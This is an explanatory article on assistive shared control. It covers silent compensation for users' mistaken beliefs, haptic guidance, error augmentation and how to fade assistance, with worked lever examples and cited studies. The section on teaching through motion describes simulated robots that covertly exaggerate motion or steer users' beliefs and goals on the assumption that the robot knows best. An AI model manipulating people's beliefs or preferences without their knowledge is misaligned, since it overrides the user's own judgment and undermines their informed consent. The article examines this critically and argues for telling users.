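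The hardest case to resolve is collinearity, when parts of the state always vary together. Suppose two drone pilots always fly at a speed that is half their distance from the landing site. One sets the controls by distance alone, and the other by twice their speed. They would give the same commands, and no analysis of those flights could tell them apart. If an assistant then slowed the drone down, the two pilots would behave differently, and it might look as though one of them had just adapted.

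A user's slips can cause a similar problem if they last. If someone keeps pushing too far to the left for several seconds, the cursor drifts left, so its position becomes correlated with the slip. Regression will treat part of the slip as a response to the cursor's position.

In the forearm experiment, the fitted encoders are unlikely to measure user adaptation perfectly, because people probably don't respond to a moving target in an exactly linear way and may still be getting used to the latest decoder during the 20 seconds that it stays fixed. But Waggoner doesn't estimate how large the errors would be, and a theorem that different users can give the same result doesn't show that they often do. The objection is to using the fitted encoders to decide how much of the change came from the user. It doesn't affect the experiment's tracking scores, which don't depend on the regression.

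### Random probes

Waggoner suggests adding small random changes to the decoder. Because neither the user nor the adaptation rule produces them, a consistent response to them is better evidence of what the user is doing. Waggoner also proposes modelling the user's hidden state explicitly, as Tian and colleagues do, and running longer experiments without repeatedly restarting the decoder. These longer experiments might separate temporary changes in the user from lasting ones.

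Researchers already use random changes to study reaching. Cheng and Sabes (2007), in *Calibration of Visually Guided Reaching Is Driven by Error-Corrective Learning*, randomly shifted where participants saw their hand and found that a simple linear model was enough to describe how the participants adapted from one reach to the next. The random actions that the robot added in Tian and colleagues' simulations also worked as probes, but the robot added none with their 12 real participants.

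Probes can separate parts of the state that usually vary together, such as the drone's speed and distance. Even with probes, a straight line is the wrong fit for someone who stops pushing at 2, so the assistant would need to fit a curve.

Probing also takes time. In one set of simulations, Cheng and Sabes needed about 1,600 trials for an 80% chance of detecting that a random input affected learning at all. Doubling the size of the input cut this to about 400. But they point out that the input can only be so large, for reasons that include physical limits and the need to keep people from noticing it.

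The lever example shows how much accuracy the user would lose to this probing. Suppose the assistant makes a full correction from an accurate estimate, then randomly raises or lowers the gain the user experiences by 0.1. With b = 1 and a target of 3, the machine misses by 0.3 on every trial. With η = 0.2, each probe moves the user's belief by 0.02, so their next push for the same target might be 2.94 instead of 3. If readings are typically off by 0.1, as before, that shift is a fifth the size of the noise. If the assistant only compared each reading with the one before, it would need about 800 probes to estimate η with a standard error of 0.05.

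Over those 800 trials, the probes would also change the belief. Each one moves it a little up or down, and with full correction nothing pulls it back, so by the end it would typically wander by almost 0.6. Doubling the size of the probes would cut the trials to 200, but the belief would wander just as far, and the machine would miss by 0.6 each time. With partial correction, the true gain keeps pulling the belief back. The assistant could also follow every upward probe with a downward one soon after, though an attentive user might start to anticipate them.

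A random miss of 10% is a small nuisance when moving a cursor but could be dangerous when flying a drone near a wall. An assistant could probe only in open sky, but it would then be measuring how the pilot learns there, and the pilot's belief about flying near walls might well be changing at a different rate.

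## What does silent compensation do to performance and skill?

An assistant that always knew exactly what the user believed could make every command work as intended, and the user might still be helpless without it. Good results with help are weak evidence of unassisted skill, and one can even improve while the other gets worse.

Suppose four people practise with the lever for 20 trials, aiming for a distance of 3 each time. They all start at b = 1 and learn at η = 0.2. Each has an assistant that tracks their belief perfectly, but the assistants correct different shares of the mistake. Each person then makes one push without help. The table, calculated for this reference, shows how far the machine misses the target, ignoring forgetting.

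| Share corrected, α | Average miss during practice | Miss on the first push without help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |

The four people's ranking in practice is the reverse of their ranking on the test. Anyone who judged the assistants by practice scores would choose full correction, whose user has learned nothing. Even during practice, half correction is hardly better than none, because the misses are smaller but continue for longer.

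### Testing later, and without help

Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, a report for the US Army, explain that practice scores can mislead because people may do better during practice for temporary reasons that disappear once the training conditions change. Their example is a soldier who gets a report on every shot in training but may later have to fire through dust and smoke without knowing where the shots land. They reserve the word "learning" for the relatively permanent part of the improvement. To measure it, they recommend waiting until the temporary effects have worn off, then testing everyone under the same conditions.

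Some of the gains measured right after practice are temporary. In one experiment, errors were about 30% larger two days after practice than ten minutes after it. That doesn't necessarily change which kind of training looks better, since learners forget after any kind. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* pooled studies that gave learners less feedback, and it found no significant difference between immediate and delayed tests. So for comparing methods, testing without the help may matter more than waiting a day, though a delayed test is still the better guide to what someone will be able to do next month.

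### The guidance hypothesis

Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed the *guidance hypothesis* in a 1984 review of research on feedback, mostly *knowledge of results*, such as telling someone after each attempt that they were 40 milliseconds too slow. According to the hypothesis, frequent feedback steers people to the right answer during practice, but they come to rely on it and don't learn to notice their own errors, so when it stops they do worse than people who had less of it. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, describe this as a fundamental principle in textbooks. They use the term *reversal effect* for the pattern in which frequent feedback looks better during practice and reduced feedback looks better afterward.

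Schmidt and Shapiro point out a serious flaw in the early evidence. In two of the main experiments, everyone received ten scores, and the researchers made feedback less frequent by adding attempts without scores. People who got a score on 10% of their attempts therefore practised 100 times, while those who got one every time practised only ten times. The first group would be expected to learn more from the extra practice alone.

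Schmidt and Shapiro's own first experiment removed this flaw. In it, 48 students tried to push a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, in exactly 550 milliseconds. One group got a score after each of 102 attempts and another after every third attempt. A third group made only 34 attempts, all scored. When tested two days later without scores, the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or consistency. Schmidt and Shapiro report the predicted reversal in other experiments from the same project, but Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) concluded from a meta-analysis that it appears only under certain conditions.

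A learner gets a score after a movement, but an assistant intervenes during it. In *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite extended the guidance hypothesis to physical guidance, which they treated as a heavily guiding form of feedback. They compared two forms of feedback, each at two frequencies, and the paper's subtitle reports support for the hypothesis.

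Physical guidance, unlike a score, also changes how the task responds to the learner. A person can rely on the guidance and fail to learn, or can learn well but learn how the machine responds with the guidance on. The lever's user learned nothing under full correction, and learned the wrong gain under half correction based on a fixed estimate.

### When guidance left people worse off

Oquendo, Coad and colleagues (2023), in *Haptic Guidance and Haptic Error Amplification*, tested guidance on people with less than an hour's experience on a surgical robot. Participants sat at the surgeon's console and moved a virtual ring along a curved wire, passing it from one hand to the other halfway. The controls pushed one group's hands towards the ideal position and angle and a second group's hands away from them. A third group felt no added force. Everyone practised 75 times over four days, then made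 20 attempts on the fifth day with no added force. The researchers analysed data from 38 people.

The guided group did best on every measure during training. On the fifth day, it had the worst average on the main score (time taken multiplied by errors made) and was significantly worse than the group that had felt no force (p = 0.034). The group whose controls had pushed them off course did worst in training and had the best average at the end, but its lead was not significant. All three groups had improved since the first day, by amounts that did not differ significantly.

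The test came a day after training, but the final score used only the last five of the 20 attempts, so the guided group had already had 15 attempts to get used to working alone. After full correction, the lever's user would recover almost completely over 15 attempts. Their believed gain would rise from 1 to 1.96, and they would miss by less than 2%. If the guided group's disadvantage was real, it probably involved something slower to relearn than how hard to push.

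*Negative efficacy of fixed gain error reducing shared control for training*, by Li, Patoğlu and O'Malley (2009), reports a similar result after a month of training. People practised hitting targets in virtual reality, either alone or with a controller that reduced their errors by a fixed rule. Two groups used the controller for different amounts of time in each session, and by the end of the month both performed worse without it than people who had practised alone. The researchers designed the controller using knowledge of the task and of which movements worked well, so bad guidance is not an obvious explanation.

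### When guidance helped

Steering seems to be different. In *Haptic Guidance Can Enhance Motor Learning of a Steering Task* (2008), Marchal Crespo and Reinkensmeyer had people drive a simulated wheelchair with a robotic steering wheel. Those who trained with guidance learned more than those who trained without it, and they began their turns earlier, as the wheel had done during training. The test came right after training, so the gain might have been temporary.

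In a second study, *The effect of haptic guidance, aging, and initial skill level*, Marchal-Crespo, McHughen and colleagues (2009) looked for a lasting gain in 30 young adults and 32 older ones, with average ages of 24 and 78. Everyone first drove a winding course 15 times without help. A week later, everyone drove 20 more laps. For the first 15, half of them used a wheel that corrected their errors, less strongly as they improved, and they drove the last five without guidance. The others drove all 20 without guidance. Everyone took the retention test a week after that.

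The young drivers who trained with guidance reduced their errors more (p = 0.042), but this result is from a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the older drivers, the difference was not significant even with the one-tailed test (p = 0.16). Less skilled drivers of both ages seemed to benefit more, but the p-values were borderline, and the researchers split the groups by skill after seeing a trend in that direction.

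Young drivers gained from guidance in the curves but not on the straights, and guided drivers of both ages straightened up sooner after a turn. Marchal-Crespo and colleagues think guidance is good at teaching drivers when to act. On a straight, a driver only has to respond to small errors, so guidance that removes those errors leaves the driver nothing to learn from.

Guidance may also help people who can't get started on their own. *Haptic guidance for enhancing human motor learning* describes children aged 3 to 10 learning to steer a powered wheelchair. Only those who trained with guidance improved. In the surgical experiment, too, the effect of each kind of training on the main score depended on how well people had done at the start (p = 0.015). Guidance seemed to suit the weaker beginners better. But the fitted trend for the guided group, taken literally, implies that the best beginners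 finished worst, and a trend based on 13 people isn't a safe basis for deciding who should get help.

Both sets of results are compatible with the guidance hypothesis if what matters is how practice ends. The surgical trainees had guidance until the day before the test, whereas the steering group's guidance was already weak when it stopped, and those drivers then practised alone. The steering results are therefore evidence for help that goes away. An assistant that silently corrects every command for years is more like the fixed controller in the month-long study.

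### From guided hands to corrected beliefs

These experiments all pushed people's hands towards a movement that the designer already knew to be right, and none corrected for a mistaken belief. Powell (2010), in *Implementation and Analysis of Shared-Control Guidance Paradigms for Improved Robot-Mediated Training*, starts from the observation that many tasks have a clearly defined best path or strategy. Correcting for a mistaken belief doesn't require a known best path or strategy, because the assistant changes what the user's commands do rather than guiding their hands.

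If a robot guided the lever user's hand for a target of 3, it would stop the lever at 1.5, and the user would feel the correct push. With silent compensation, the user pushes 3 and the machine travels 3, so they never make the correct push or see what it does. They lose the demonstration that seems to have helped the drivers. They also still see no errors, and that absence probably held back the other guided learners. On this comparison, silent compensation should be worse than physical guidance for teaching people how a machine responds.

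Silent compensation might be better than physical guidance for learning the rest of the task. Someone whose hands are being guided can follow along without making decisions. Marchal-Crespo and colleagues saw signs of this in a pilot study of a pinball-like game, where guidance removed all the error on some attempts and gave no advantage over practising alone. A user whose commands are corrected still has to decide where to go and when. Someone who can't keep a drone in the air for ten seconds will learn little about choosing a route or judging a landing. With their commands corrected, they could practise both, even though their feel for the controls stays wrong.

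The steering study also differs from silent compensation because its drivers knew they had help. The researchers asked them to follow the wheel lightly and cooperate as its guidance weakened, and told them when the guidance would stop. The drivers knew they would soon need the skill, which gave them a reason to prepare that a user unaware of the help doesn't have.

### What the Lunar Lander players thought they understood

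Reddy and colleagues did correct a mistaken belief, or at least the internal model that best explained how people played. They also asked the 12 players to rate statements about the game from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The ratings below are averages.

| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
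| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I enjoyed playing the game | 3.92 | 5.92 |

Players felt they understood the physics better when software altered how the lander responded. In one sense they may have been right, because the correction was meant to make the lander behave as they already expected. With full correction, the lever's user could truthfully say that the machine always goes where they expect, but they would still overshoot without help.

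The ratings may also reflect success more than understanding, since people who have just landed several times will probably feel more confident about the physics, whatever they have learned. Either way, a designer can't use a user's confidence to judge when they are ready to work unassisted, because the assistance raises that confidence by itself.

The assistant replaced a player's action whenever another one came closer to what the player seemed to expect. Even so, players agreed slightly more with the statement "My actions were carried out" with assistance than without it, although the difference was not significant. They may not have noticed the replacements, or they may have taken "my actions" to mean what they were trying to do. The paper doesn't report what players knew about the help.

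It also reports no separate test of skill after assistance. The study's design would allow a rough one, because some players had 45 assisted episodes before their 45 unassisted ones. Their first unassisted landings could be compared with the first landings of players who started without assistance, to see whether assisted play had taught them anything. A comparison with those other players' last unassisted landings would better show whether it had taught them as much as playing alone. With only 12 players, only a very large difference would show up. A proper test would use more players and bring them back on another day.

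### The case for saying nothing

Unassisted skill isn't always worth having. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot arm that helps people in wheelchairs with everyday tasks such as opening the fridge. The arm learns a task from the user's repeated attempts and gradually takes over more of it. For someone whose hands can't make the fine movements the joystick requires, more practice without help may never be enough. They may have no mistaken belief about the arm to correct. A retention test would measure a skill that they can't acquire and don't need while the arm works.

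The same can be true of people without impairments if the help is always there. Power steering changes how much effort it takes to turn a car's wheels, and few drivers feel they should train without it. Oquendo and colleagues similarly suggest that guidance may be useful to surgeons if they also have it during the operation. Their guided group performed best while the guidance lasted.

Practice can also be too dangerous. Marchal-Crespo and colleagues mention that trainers physically guide people relearning to walk after a neurological injury, and gymnasts learning flips, to prevent bad errors. A drone pilot near a crowd shouldn't learn how the drone really handles by crashing it. Some users also just want the system to work, such as someone who hires a drone for one afternoon to film a wedding. The Lunar Lander players enjoyed the game far more with help.

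### The case against

The most practical objection is that the help sometimes stops. If an assistant with full correction fails, the lever's user misses by 3 when aiming at a target at 3. They learn from this as they would from any unassisted trial, so they miss by 2 at the next failure and by 1.41 at the one after that. If they never forget, their misses over many failures add up to about 11, the same total as for someone who learned alone from the start. Silent compensation has only postponed their errors from early practice, when they might have chosen a safe place to make them, to whenever the assistant happens to fail.

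Users do worse if they forget some of what they learn. If the assistant fails once in 100 trials and the user loses 1% of what they have learned on each trial between failures, only about 37% of each lesson is left by the next failure. They could keep making large errors for years. But if failures are so rare that the user experiences only one or two, they do better overall than someone who learned alone, provided that neither failure is a disaster.

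Some assistants also stop helping by design. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot arm returns control to the user when it doesn't recognise what they are doing. This is sensible, since a wrong guess could stop the user from doing the task. But it means that users get the least help with new or unusual tasks, after practising mostly with more. The equivalent for a belief correction would be a lever whose response doubled without warning whenever the assistant's confidence fell too low.

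Another objection is that people change machines. A user whose lever has always been corrected may overshoot by 100% on an identical lever without an assistant. True knowledge of the first lever would transfer perfectly to the identical lever, but it would be less useful on one with a gain of 1, where the user's mistaken belief about the first lever would be correct. How much real users lose therefore depends on how similar their machines are. The steering experiments didn't test this, because the wheelchair's speed and the course were the same in training and at the test.

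Finally, users may reasonably want to know that software is altering their commands, even if knowing wouldn't make them more skilled. If the assistant replaces a pilot's command and the drone hits a wall, a pilot who doesn't know about the assistant will blame themselves. Users who don't know there is anything to learn also can't decide whether they want lessons, or practise for when the assistant fails.

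This is an objection to secrecy more than to compensation. The arguments from impairment, convenience and danger show that a user need not *learn* the true dynamics, but none is a reason to hide the assistant. A better argument for hiding it is that information can change how people act. A user who hears the true gain may correct their pushes at once, which would make the assistant's estimate out of date. Telling them only that the software adjusts their commands so that the machine responds as they expect gives them less reason to push differently, and would at least let them ask for the details.

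## Can the assistant teach the user the true dynamics?

An assistant that corrects for a mistaken belief already has a model of the true dynamics, so it could try to teach the user that model. For the lever, it could explain in one sentence that the machine moves twice as far as the user thinks. The way a heavy robot arm lags behind its controls is harder to describe, and a user who has heard the description may still mistime their commands. A robot can also teach by changing how it moves in response to the user's actions.

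### Exaggerating the lever

The lever's user starts out believing that the gain is 1 when it is really 2, and corrects a fifth of each error (η = 0.2). In ordinary practice, their belief takes 11 trials to pass 1.9. If the assistant multiplies every command by 1.5, the user experiences a gain of 3, and their belief passes 1.9 in three trials, rising to 1.4, then 1.72, then 1.98. The assistant must then stop exaggerating, because one more trial would take the belief to 2.18, and with continued practice the user would come to believe that the gain is 3. (As before, these figures were calculated for this reference.)

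The user learns quickly from the exaggeration but makes larger errors at first. With a target of 3, the user's first push sends the machine to 9, a miss of 6, compared with a miss of 3 with the plain lever. The misses over all trials total about 12, close to the 11 or so in ordinary practice, but with the exaggeration nearly all of the error occurs in three trials.

This lesson corresponds to α = −1 and e = 1 in the earlier formula for the assisted gain, αe + (1 − α)g. The assistant hides part of the user's mistake when α is positive and magnifies it when α is negative.

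### Planning a lesson

An assistant has to predict how the user will learn before it can decide how much to exaggerate and when to stop. Tian and colleagues fitted a learning rule to people's commands, and the second half of their method uses that rule to plan the robot's actions.

The planner works with a state that has two parts, the physical state x and the user's current belief θ. Each robot action affects both, because it moves the machine and also changes what the user sees. The planner's reward at each moment is

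reward = −‖θ − θ*‖² − ‖u − u_user‖²

Here θ* is the true dynamics, u_user is the user's command, and u is the command the robot executes, an equal blend of the user's command and the robot's own. The first term penalises the gap between the user's belief and the true dynamics, and the second penalises interference with the user's command.

Exaggeration can help even though this formula has no term for it, because a bigger surprise moves the user's belief further, and a belief that is accurate early on avoids the penalty on every later step. Once the gap between the user's belief and the true dynamics is small, interfering does more harm than good, so the robot should stop by itself.

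The two terms have equal weight but measure different things, so their balance depends on the units. For the lever with a target of 3, three trials of exaggeration lower the penalty from the first term by about 1.3 and raise the penalty from the second by about 4.2, so the planner would not choose this lesson. With a target of 1, the pushes are a third as large and the increase in the second penalty falls to about 0.5, so the same lesson is worthwhile. A designer who used this reward would have to choose the balance deliberately.

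Tian and colleagues trained the planner by trial and error on simulated users. They compared it with a robot that left users alone, one that disturbed their commands at random, and one that planned with the users' actual learning rule. The planner with the fitted rule aligned users' beliefs with the true dynamics faster than leaving them alone or disturbing their commands at random, and did about as well as the one with the actual rule. In three of the four combinations of task and learner, it also stopped intervening once the belief was accurate enough. It kept intervening in the fourth, which paired the robot arm with the threshold learner, who ignores weak evidence.

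In the lever example, a user who ignores differences in gain smaller than 0.15 would stop learning in ordinary practice once they believe the gain is about 1.87, but would reach about 1.95 if the assistant doubled each difference. For this user, exaggeration speeds up learning and also makes errors large enough to notice.

### Ten people and a biased arm

Tian and colleagues then tested the method on 10 new participants, none of whom had supplied data for the learning rule, as 12 other people had. Each participant used the same webcam controls to steer a seven-joint Jaco robot arm around four goals arranged in a diamond on a table. After a practice round with the arm's normal dynamics, the software made the arm drift in one direction, as if it were a different robot. In one condition the robot taught participants about the drift, and in the other they had to work it out themselves.

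Each person did both conditions, with the drift along a different axis each time so that they could not simply reuse what they had learned. Between the two, they did another round with the normal arm to "reset" their expectations. Each condition had three demonstrations of about a minute each.

The planner did exaggerate the arm's drift early in the lesson, taking it further off course than the drift alone would have. Participants then kept closer to the diamond than those learning alone, who wove around the path throughout.

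Tian and colleagues measured the distance at each moment between a participant's command and the best command under the arm's true dynamics, as a proxy for what the participant believed about the arm. Commands were significantly closer to the best ones with teaching than without it (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001). However, participants' ratings of how well they had performed (p = 0.689) and how well they understood the arm (p = 0.299) did not differ significantly.

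Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions were too short for people to feel a difference, which may be right. The result is the reverse of what happened in Lunar Lander, where players felt they understood the physics better while software was changing it. But because learning was measured by a proxy, participants may instead have learned less than their commands suggest.

A lever user chooses a push before seeing the result, so the push reflects what they believe, whereas someone steering a robot arm watches it move and reacts. If the robot exaggerates a drift to the left, a participant may steer harder to the right because they can see the arm going left. That command could be closer to the best one even if they expect no drift on the next lap. The proxy also covers the period when the robot was supplying half of the movement, so it measures performance during the lesson.

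The study with people could have separated these explanations by having participants steer the drifting arm for another minute with the teaching switched off, and ideally again a week later. It also left out the random disturbances used for comparison in the simulations, so it can't show whether the planned lesson helped or whether any extra disturbance would have made people pay more attention to the drift.

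*AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) did include an unassisted test. Its coach helps people race a simulated drone through gates by blending an expert program's commands with theirs. The coach sometimes withholds help so that the pilot makes mistakes and learns from them, rather than exaggerating the drone's behaviour. During training, the researchers rewarded the coach for gains in the pilot's own skill, regardless of assisted lap times.

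After about 40 minutes with this coach, pilots' lap times without help were 27.9% shorter than before (p = 0.005), and they failed less often. But nobody practised without a coach, so some of that gain may have come from the 15 laps of practice alone. The abstract reports significant gains over two other AI coaches, but the direct comparisons gave p-values between 0.09 and 0.16, with 11 people in each group. The test also came right after the coaching, so it didn't measure whether the gains lasted.

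The coach was trained on an assumed rule for how pilots learn, in which simulated pilots had a certain chance of improving after each success or failure. Wang and colleagues varied these chances from one training episode to the next, so the coach had to work for many kinds of learner. Unlike a planner built on one average rule, the coach therefore has some protection against a wrong rule, as long as real pilots fall within the range it was trained on.

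### Making errors bigger

*Error augmentation* is a simpler way to exaggerate, and it needs no learning rule. A robot or a display magnifies the difference between what a person did and what they should have done. *A novel Movement Amplification environment*, which describes a related method for training people to walk, suggests that magnifying errors might help by providing stronger feedback and by revealing mistakes that were too small to perceive.

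If the assistant doubles the lever's error, the machine travels

d + 2·[(g/b)·d − d] = (2g − b)·u

The user experiences a gain of 2g − b, which is 3 when they believe the gain is 1 and falls towards 2 as their belief improves. The gap between the believed and true gain shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η on each trial, or 0.6 when η = 0.2, so the belief passes 1.9 in five trials. The user learns more slowly than with constant exaggeration, but this exaggeration fades by itself and doesn't require an estimate of the user's belief. The assistant only needs to know the target and where the machine would have stopped.

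That makes it safer when the assistant is wrong about how the user learns. The table shows what happens if an assistant plans three trials for a user with learning rate η = 0.2, but the user actually has a different one.

| User's actual learning rate, η | Belief after three ordinary trials | With doubled errors | With a constant gain of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.27 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.78 | 1.98 |
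| 0.5 | 1.88 | 2 | 2.75 |

The slow learner doesn't reach the true gain but gets closer to it than they would have with ordinary practice. The fast learner does much worse with the constant exaggeration. They finish the lesson believing that the gain is 2.75, and their next unassisted push falls 27% short. If the assistant doubles their errors instead, they learn the true gain exactly. But if it tripled the errors of someone who corrects 70% of each one, their belief would overshoot the true gain by a little more each time.

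The experiments are promising for simple movements. In *Visual error augmentation enhances learning in three dimensions*, people had to cope with a complete reversal of their movements. Everyone improved during training, but those who trained with magnified errors did better in the evaluation and kept their advantage after the magnification was removed. They also stopped less often at first, perhaps because they could see their mistakes more clearly. So magnifying errors doesn't necessarily slow early practice.

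Magnifying an accidental error can teach the user something false about the machine. Suppose the lever's user has fully learned the gain but accidentally pushes 1.8 instead of 1.5. The machine would normally travel 3.6, which the user would expect if they felt how hard they had pushed. If the assistant doubles the error, the machine travels 4.2, and the user's belief about the gain shifts from the correct value of 2 to 2.07.

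*Error Fields* (Aghamohammadi, Bittmann and colleagues, 2023) tests a method that should reduce this problem. A robot magnifies a person's likely errors more than their unlikely ones. In a study of 22 healthy people learning to move with altered visual feedback, this reduced error 264% more than the control training did, or about 3.6 times as much. A ratio like that can be large because the controls improved very little, but the result does support fitting the method to each person's mistakes.

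The case is weaker outside such tasks. In the surgical experiment, the trainees whose controls pushed them off course did not finish significantly ahead. *The effects of error-augmentation versus error-reduction paradigms in robotic therapy* (Liu, Li and Lamontagne, 2018), a review of arm training after a stroke, begins by noting that researchers had not agreed on which approach works better. *Effect of Error Augmentation on Brain Activation and Motor Learning* (Marchal-Crespo, Michels and colleagues, 2017) describes great potential for simple tasks but says that little is known about complex ones, such as relearning to walk.

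The drawback of larger errors during practice is also clearest in walking. Marchal-Crespo, Tsangaridis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Haptic Error Modulation Outperforms Visual Error Amplification* that a large error in gait training can make someone stumble or fall, and that a person who keeps making large errors may lose motivation. Showing a magnified error on a screen would avoid the physical danger, but in their study it taught a new walking pattern less well than changing the forces people felt.

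### Drills on separate skills

Drills let people practise with the system's true dynamics. *Assistive Teaching of Motor Control Tasks to Humans* (Srivastava, Bıyık and colleagues, 2022) had people park a simulated car with an awkward joystick and write Balinese characters with a mouse. Software cut recordings of expert performances into short segments and grouped similar ones into skills, such as reversing or drawing a particular curve. It then showed people examples to imitate.

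People who practised separate skills improved significantly more than those who spent about the same time on whole performances (p < 0.05 for both tasks). For parking, dividing the recordings into equal lengths of time worked significantly worse than having the software look for skills, but this was not the case for writing, perhaps because almost any piece of a word is a recognisable shape.

The researchers also joined skills into sequences that often occur together and had people repeat them. These drills were no better than practising the same skills separately. The software then chose drills for each person based on which skills the expert had used and the learner hadn't. These individual drills seemed to help more than practising skills separately, but the evidence was borderline (p ≈ 0.06 for writing and 0.09 for parking).

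The drills also made practice less pleasant for people learning to park, who rated their sessions less helpful than people who had practised separate skills did. The drills often involved reversing, which many found difficult. Afterwards, though, in situations where the expert reversed into the space, people who had done the drills tried to do the same 53% of the time, compared with 27% for the others.

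Srivastava and colleagues did not model how each drill would change a learner, because they say no tractable model of this exists for motor tasks. They assume that people improve by practising the skills they lack and copying how an expert performs them. If that is wrong for someone, the main harm is wasted practice. A driver who can already park well without reversing might spend an hour on a skill they didn't need, but the car would still respond as it normally does, so the drill would not mislead them about how strongly it responds to the controls.

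Because people copy an expert's movements, they may learn what to do without learning why it works. The test scenarios differed from the practised ones, so the participants had learned something they could apply more widely. But the study didn't test whether they could predict how the car would respond to an unfamiliar command, which would be better evidence of an accurate internal model. It also didn't test anyone days later.

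### Explaining in words and pictures

An explanation can immediately change what someone does, as it did for the people described earlier who learned how to aim a rotated cursor. It can also identify a cause that would take many trials to discover.

*Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance* (Kaufman, Costa and Kimani, 2024) tested three kinds of explanation on 41 people who had never driven on a racetrack. Everyone drove in a simulator, watched an AI drive four laps, then drove again. One group heard no explanation. Another heard where the car was going, such as "to the left edge of the track". A third heard this and the reason for it, for example that a wider turn preserves momentum. The last group heard only the reasons and saw the car's path as a green line on the track.

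The people who heard only where to go kept significantly closer to the ideal path than those who heard nothing, but their top speed improved by 9 miles per hour less on average. The researchers think they concentrated on position and neglected everything else. Those who saw the line and heard the reasons also kept closer to the path, without a significant loss of speed. Those who heard both where to go and why did not do significantly better than the control group, and many called the amount of information overwhelming.

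The reasons come closest to teaching dynamics because they describe how the car behaves. One participant who heard only directions complained that without reasons they "couldn't generalize". But no group saw the line without hearing reasons, so the experiment doesn't show how much the reasons added. The whole experiment used one track, and the second drive came right after the instruction, so it also doesn't show whether participants could use what they had heard on another track or a week later.

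Explanations that respond to a learner's own attempts might waste less attention. *Generating Language Corrections for Teaching Physical Control Tasks* (Srivastava, Goodman and Sadigh, 2023) presents CORGI, a system that compares a learner's movement with an expert's and produces a short comment, such as "make it all a bit bigger". In a drawing task, 20 people got its comments, 20 got comments chosen at random and 20 got none. Over three attempts, average scores rose by 1.84 in the first group and fell by 0.17 and 0.20 in the other two. The difference was suggestive at best (p < 0.1). Learners couldn't see the expert's drawing, so the comments may have helped them work out what to draw more than how to control the pen.

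Two more recent systems give feedback after each attempt. *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning* (2026) uses a language model to comment on people's attempts to land a simulated drone, some with automated help and some without. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) reports that new robot operators improved more steadily with automatic feedback. However, this pilot study had only a few operators, and one of them had feedback on one task but not on another, so the tasks could explain the difference. Wang and colleagues' drone coach also gave spoken and visual cues, but the two coaches they compared it with did too, so their study can't show what the cues contributed.

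An assistant that explains the true dynamics doesn't need to know how the user learns from errors, but it must assume that the user can turn a sentence into a movement. If they can't, the explanation has wasted their attention, though they can at least ask a question. A lever user who pushes correctly because of an explanation, but still has the old expectation, might go back to pushing too hard when tired or in a hurry. They probably still need practice to make their expectation match the explanation.

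### Is teaching through motion manipulation?

A user might reasonably object if they learned that a robot had moved strangely on purpose to change their beliefs. Tian and colleagues model users as acting as though the robot contributes nothing, so such a user takes the exaggerated drift as evidence about the arm itself. In the lever example, the assistant shows the user a gain of 3 on a machine whose gain is 2, and the lesson works only if the user believes what they see.

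The obvious reply is that the assistant is trying to teach the user something true. The user learns what practice with accurate feedback would have taught them, only sooner, and no longer depends on the assistant. Silently compensating for the user's mistake is worse by this standard, because it can leave them with a false belief for years.

This is a good reply, but it depends on the lesson working. The fast learner in the table ends with a belief of 2.75 and has no reason to doubt it unless someone has mentioned the exaggeration. Ordinary practice would soon correct the belief, provided the learner gets some before the error matters.

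A designer can also use the same mathematics to push a user towards any other belief or goal by putting it in place of θ*. Tian and colleagues simulated robots that changed what users wanted. In one case, a user was about to put an object in one of three trays without noticing that only one had room. In another, a user preferred to move straight towards a cup, although a grasp from above was more likely to succeed. The robots were rewarded for completing the task with little interference, and influencing the user emerged as an efficient way to do that. The researchers assumed for these simulations that "the robot knows best".

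The reply about true beliefs works fairly well for the trays, since the other two really are too full. It works less well for the cup, because the user may be wrong about which grasp will succeed but isn't mistaken in liking straight paths. In both cases the robot could have told the user what its sensors had detected. Words can mislead too. Srivastava, Goodman and Sadigh warn that someone could give CORGI a harmful movement as its expert example, and its corrections would then guide the learner towards injury.

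Telling the user about the exaggeration answers most of the objection and need not stop them from learning. A user who knows that the assistant multiplies commands by 1.5 can divide the gain of 3 by 1.5 and immediately get the true gain of 2. A vaguer warning might make users discount what they see and learn less from each error. A learning rule fitted to users who were unaware of the exaggeration would then no longer predict how they learn. Tian and colleagues did not compare users who knew about the exaggeration with users who didn't. The drivers in the steering study knew that the wheel was guiding them and still learned, although that wheel reduced their errors.

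A short notice such as "for the next few minutes, the arm will exaggerate its drift" would probably tell a user enough to accept or refuse the lesson. A similar notice would let a drone pilot fly to open sky before the drone starts to overreact.

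## How should assistance be faded out?

*Fading* means reducing assistance over time or as the user improves. An assistant that teaches the true dynamics can stop once the user knows them, but one that compensates for the user's mistaken model has to withdraw its help some other way, or the user may never learn to work alone.

A scheduled fade lowers the help after a set number of trials, whatever the user does. A performance-based fade lowers it after a good attempt and may raise it after a bad one. A need-based fade adjusts the help during the task, so the user gets it only when a movement is going wrong.

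### A scheduled fade on the lever

The lever's user again starts at b = 1, with a true gain of 2 and a learning rate of η = 0.2. An assistant that tracks their belief perfectly corrects 95% of the mistake on the first trial and 5 percentage points less on each trial after that, reaching zero on the 20th. Each trial leaves a share 1 − η(1 − α) of the gap between the user's belief and the truth, so by the end the share left is

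0.99 × 0.98 × … × 0.80 = 0.10

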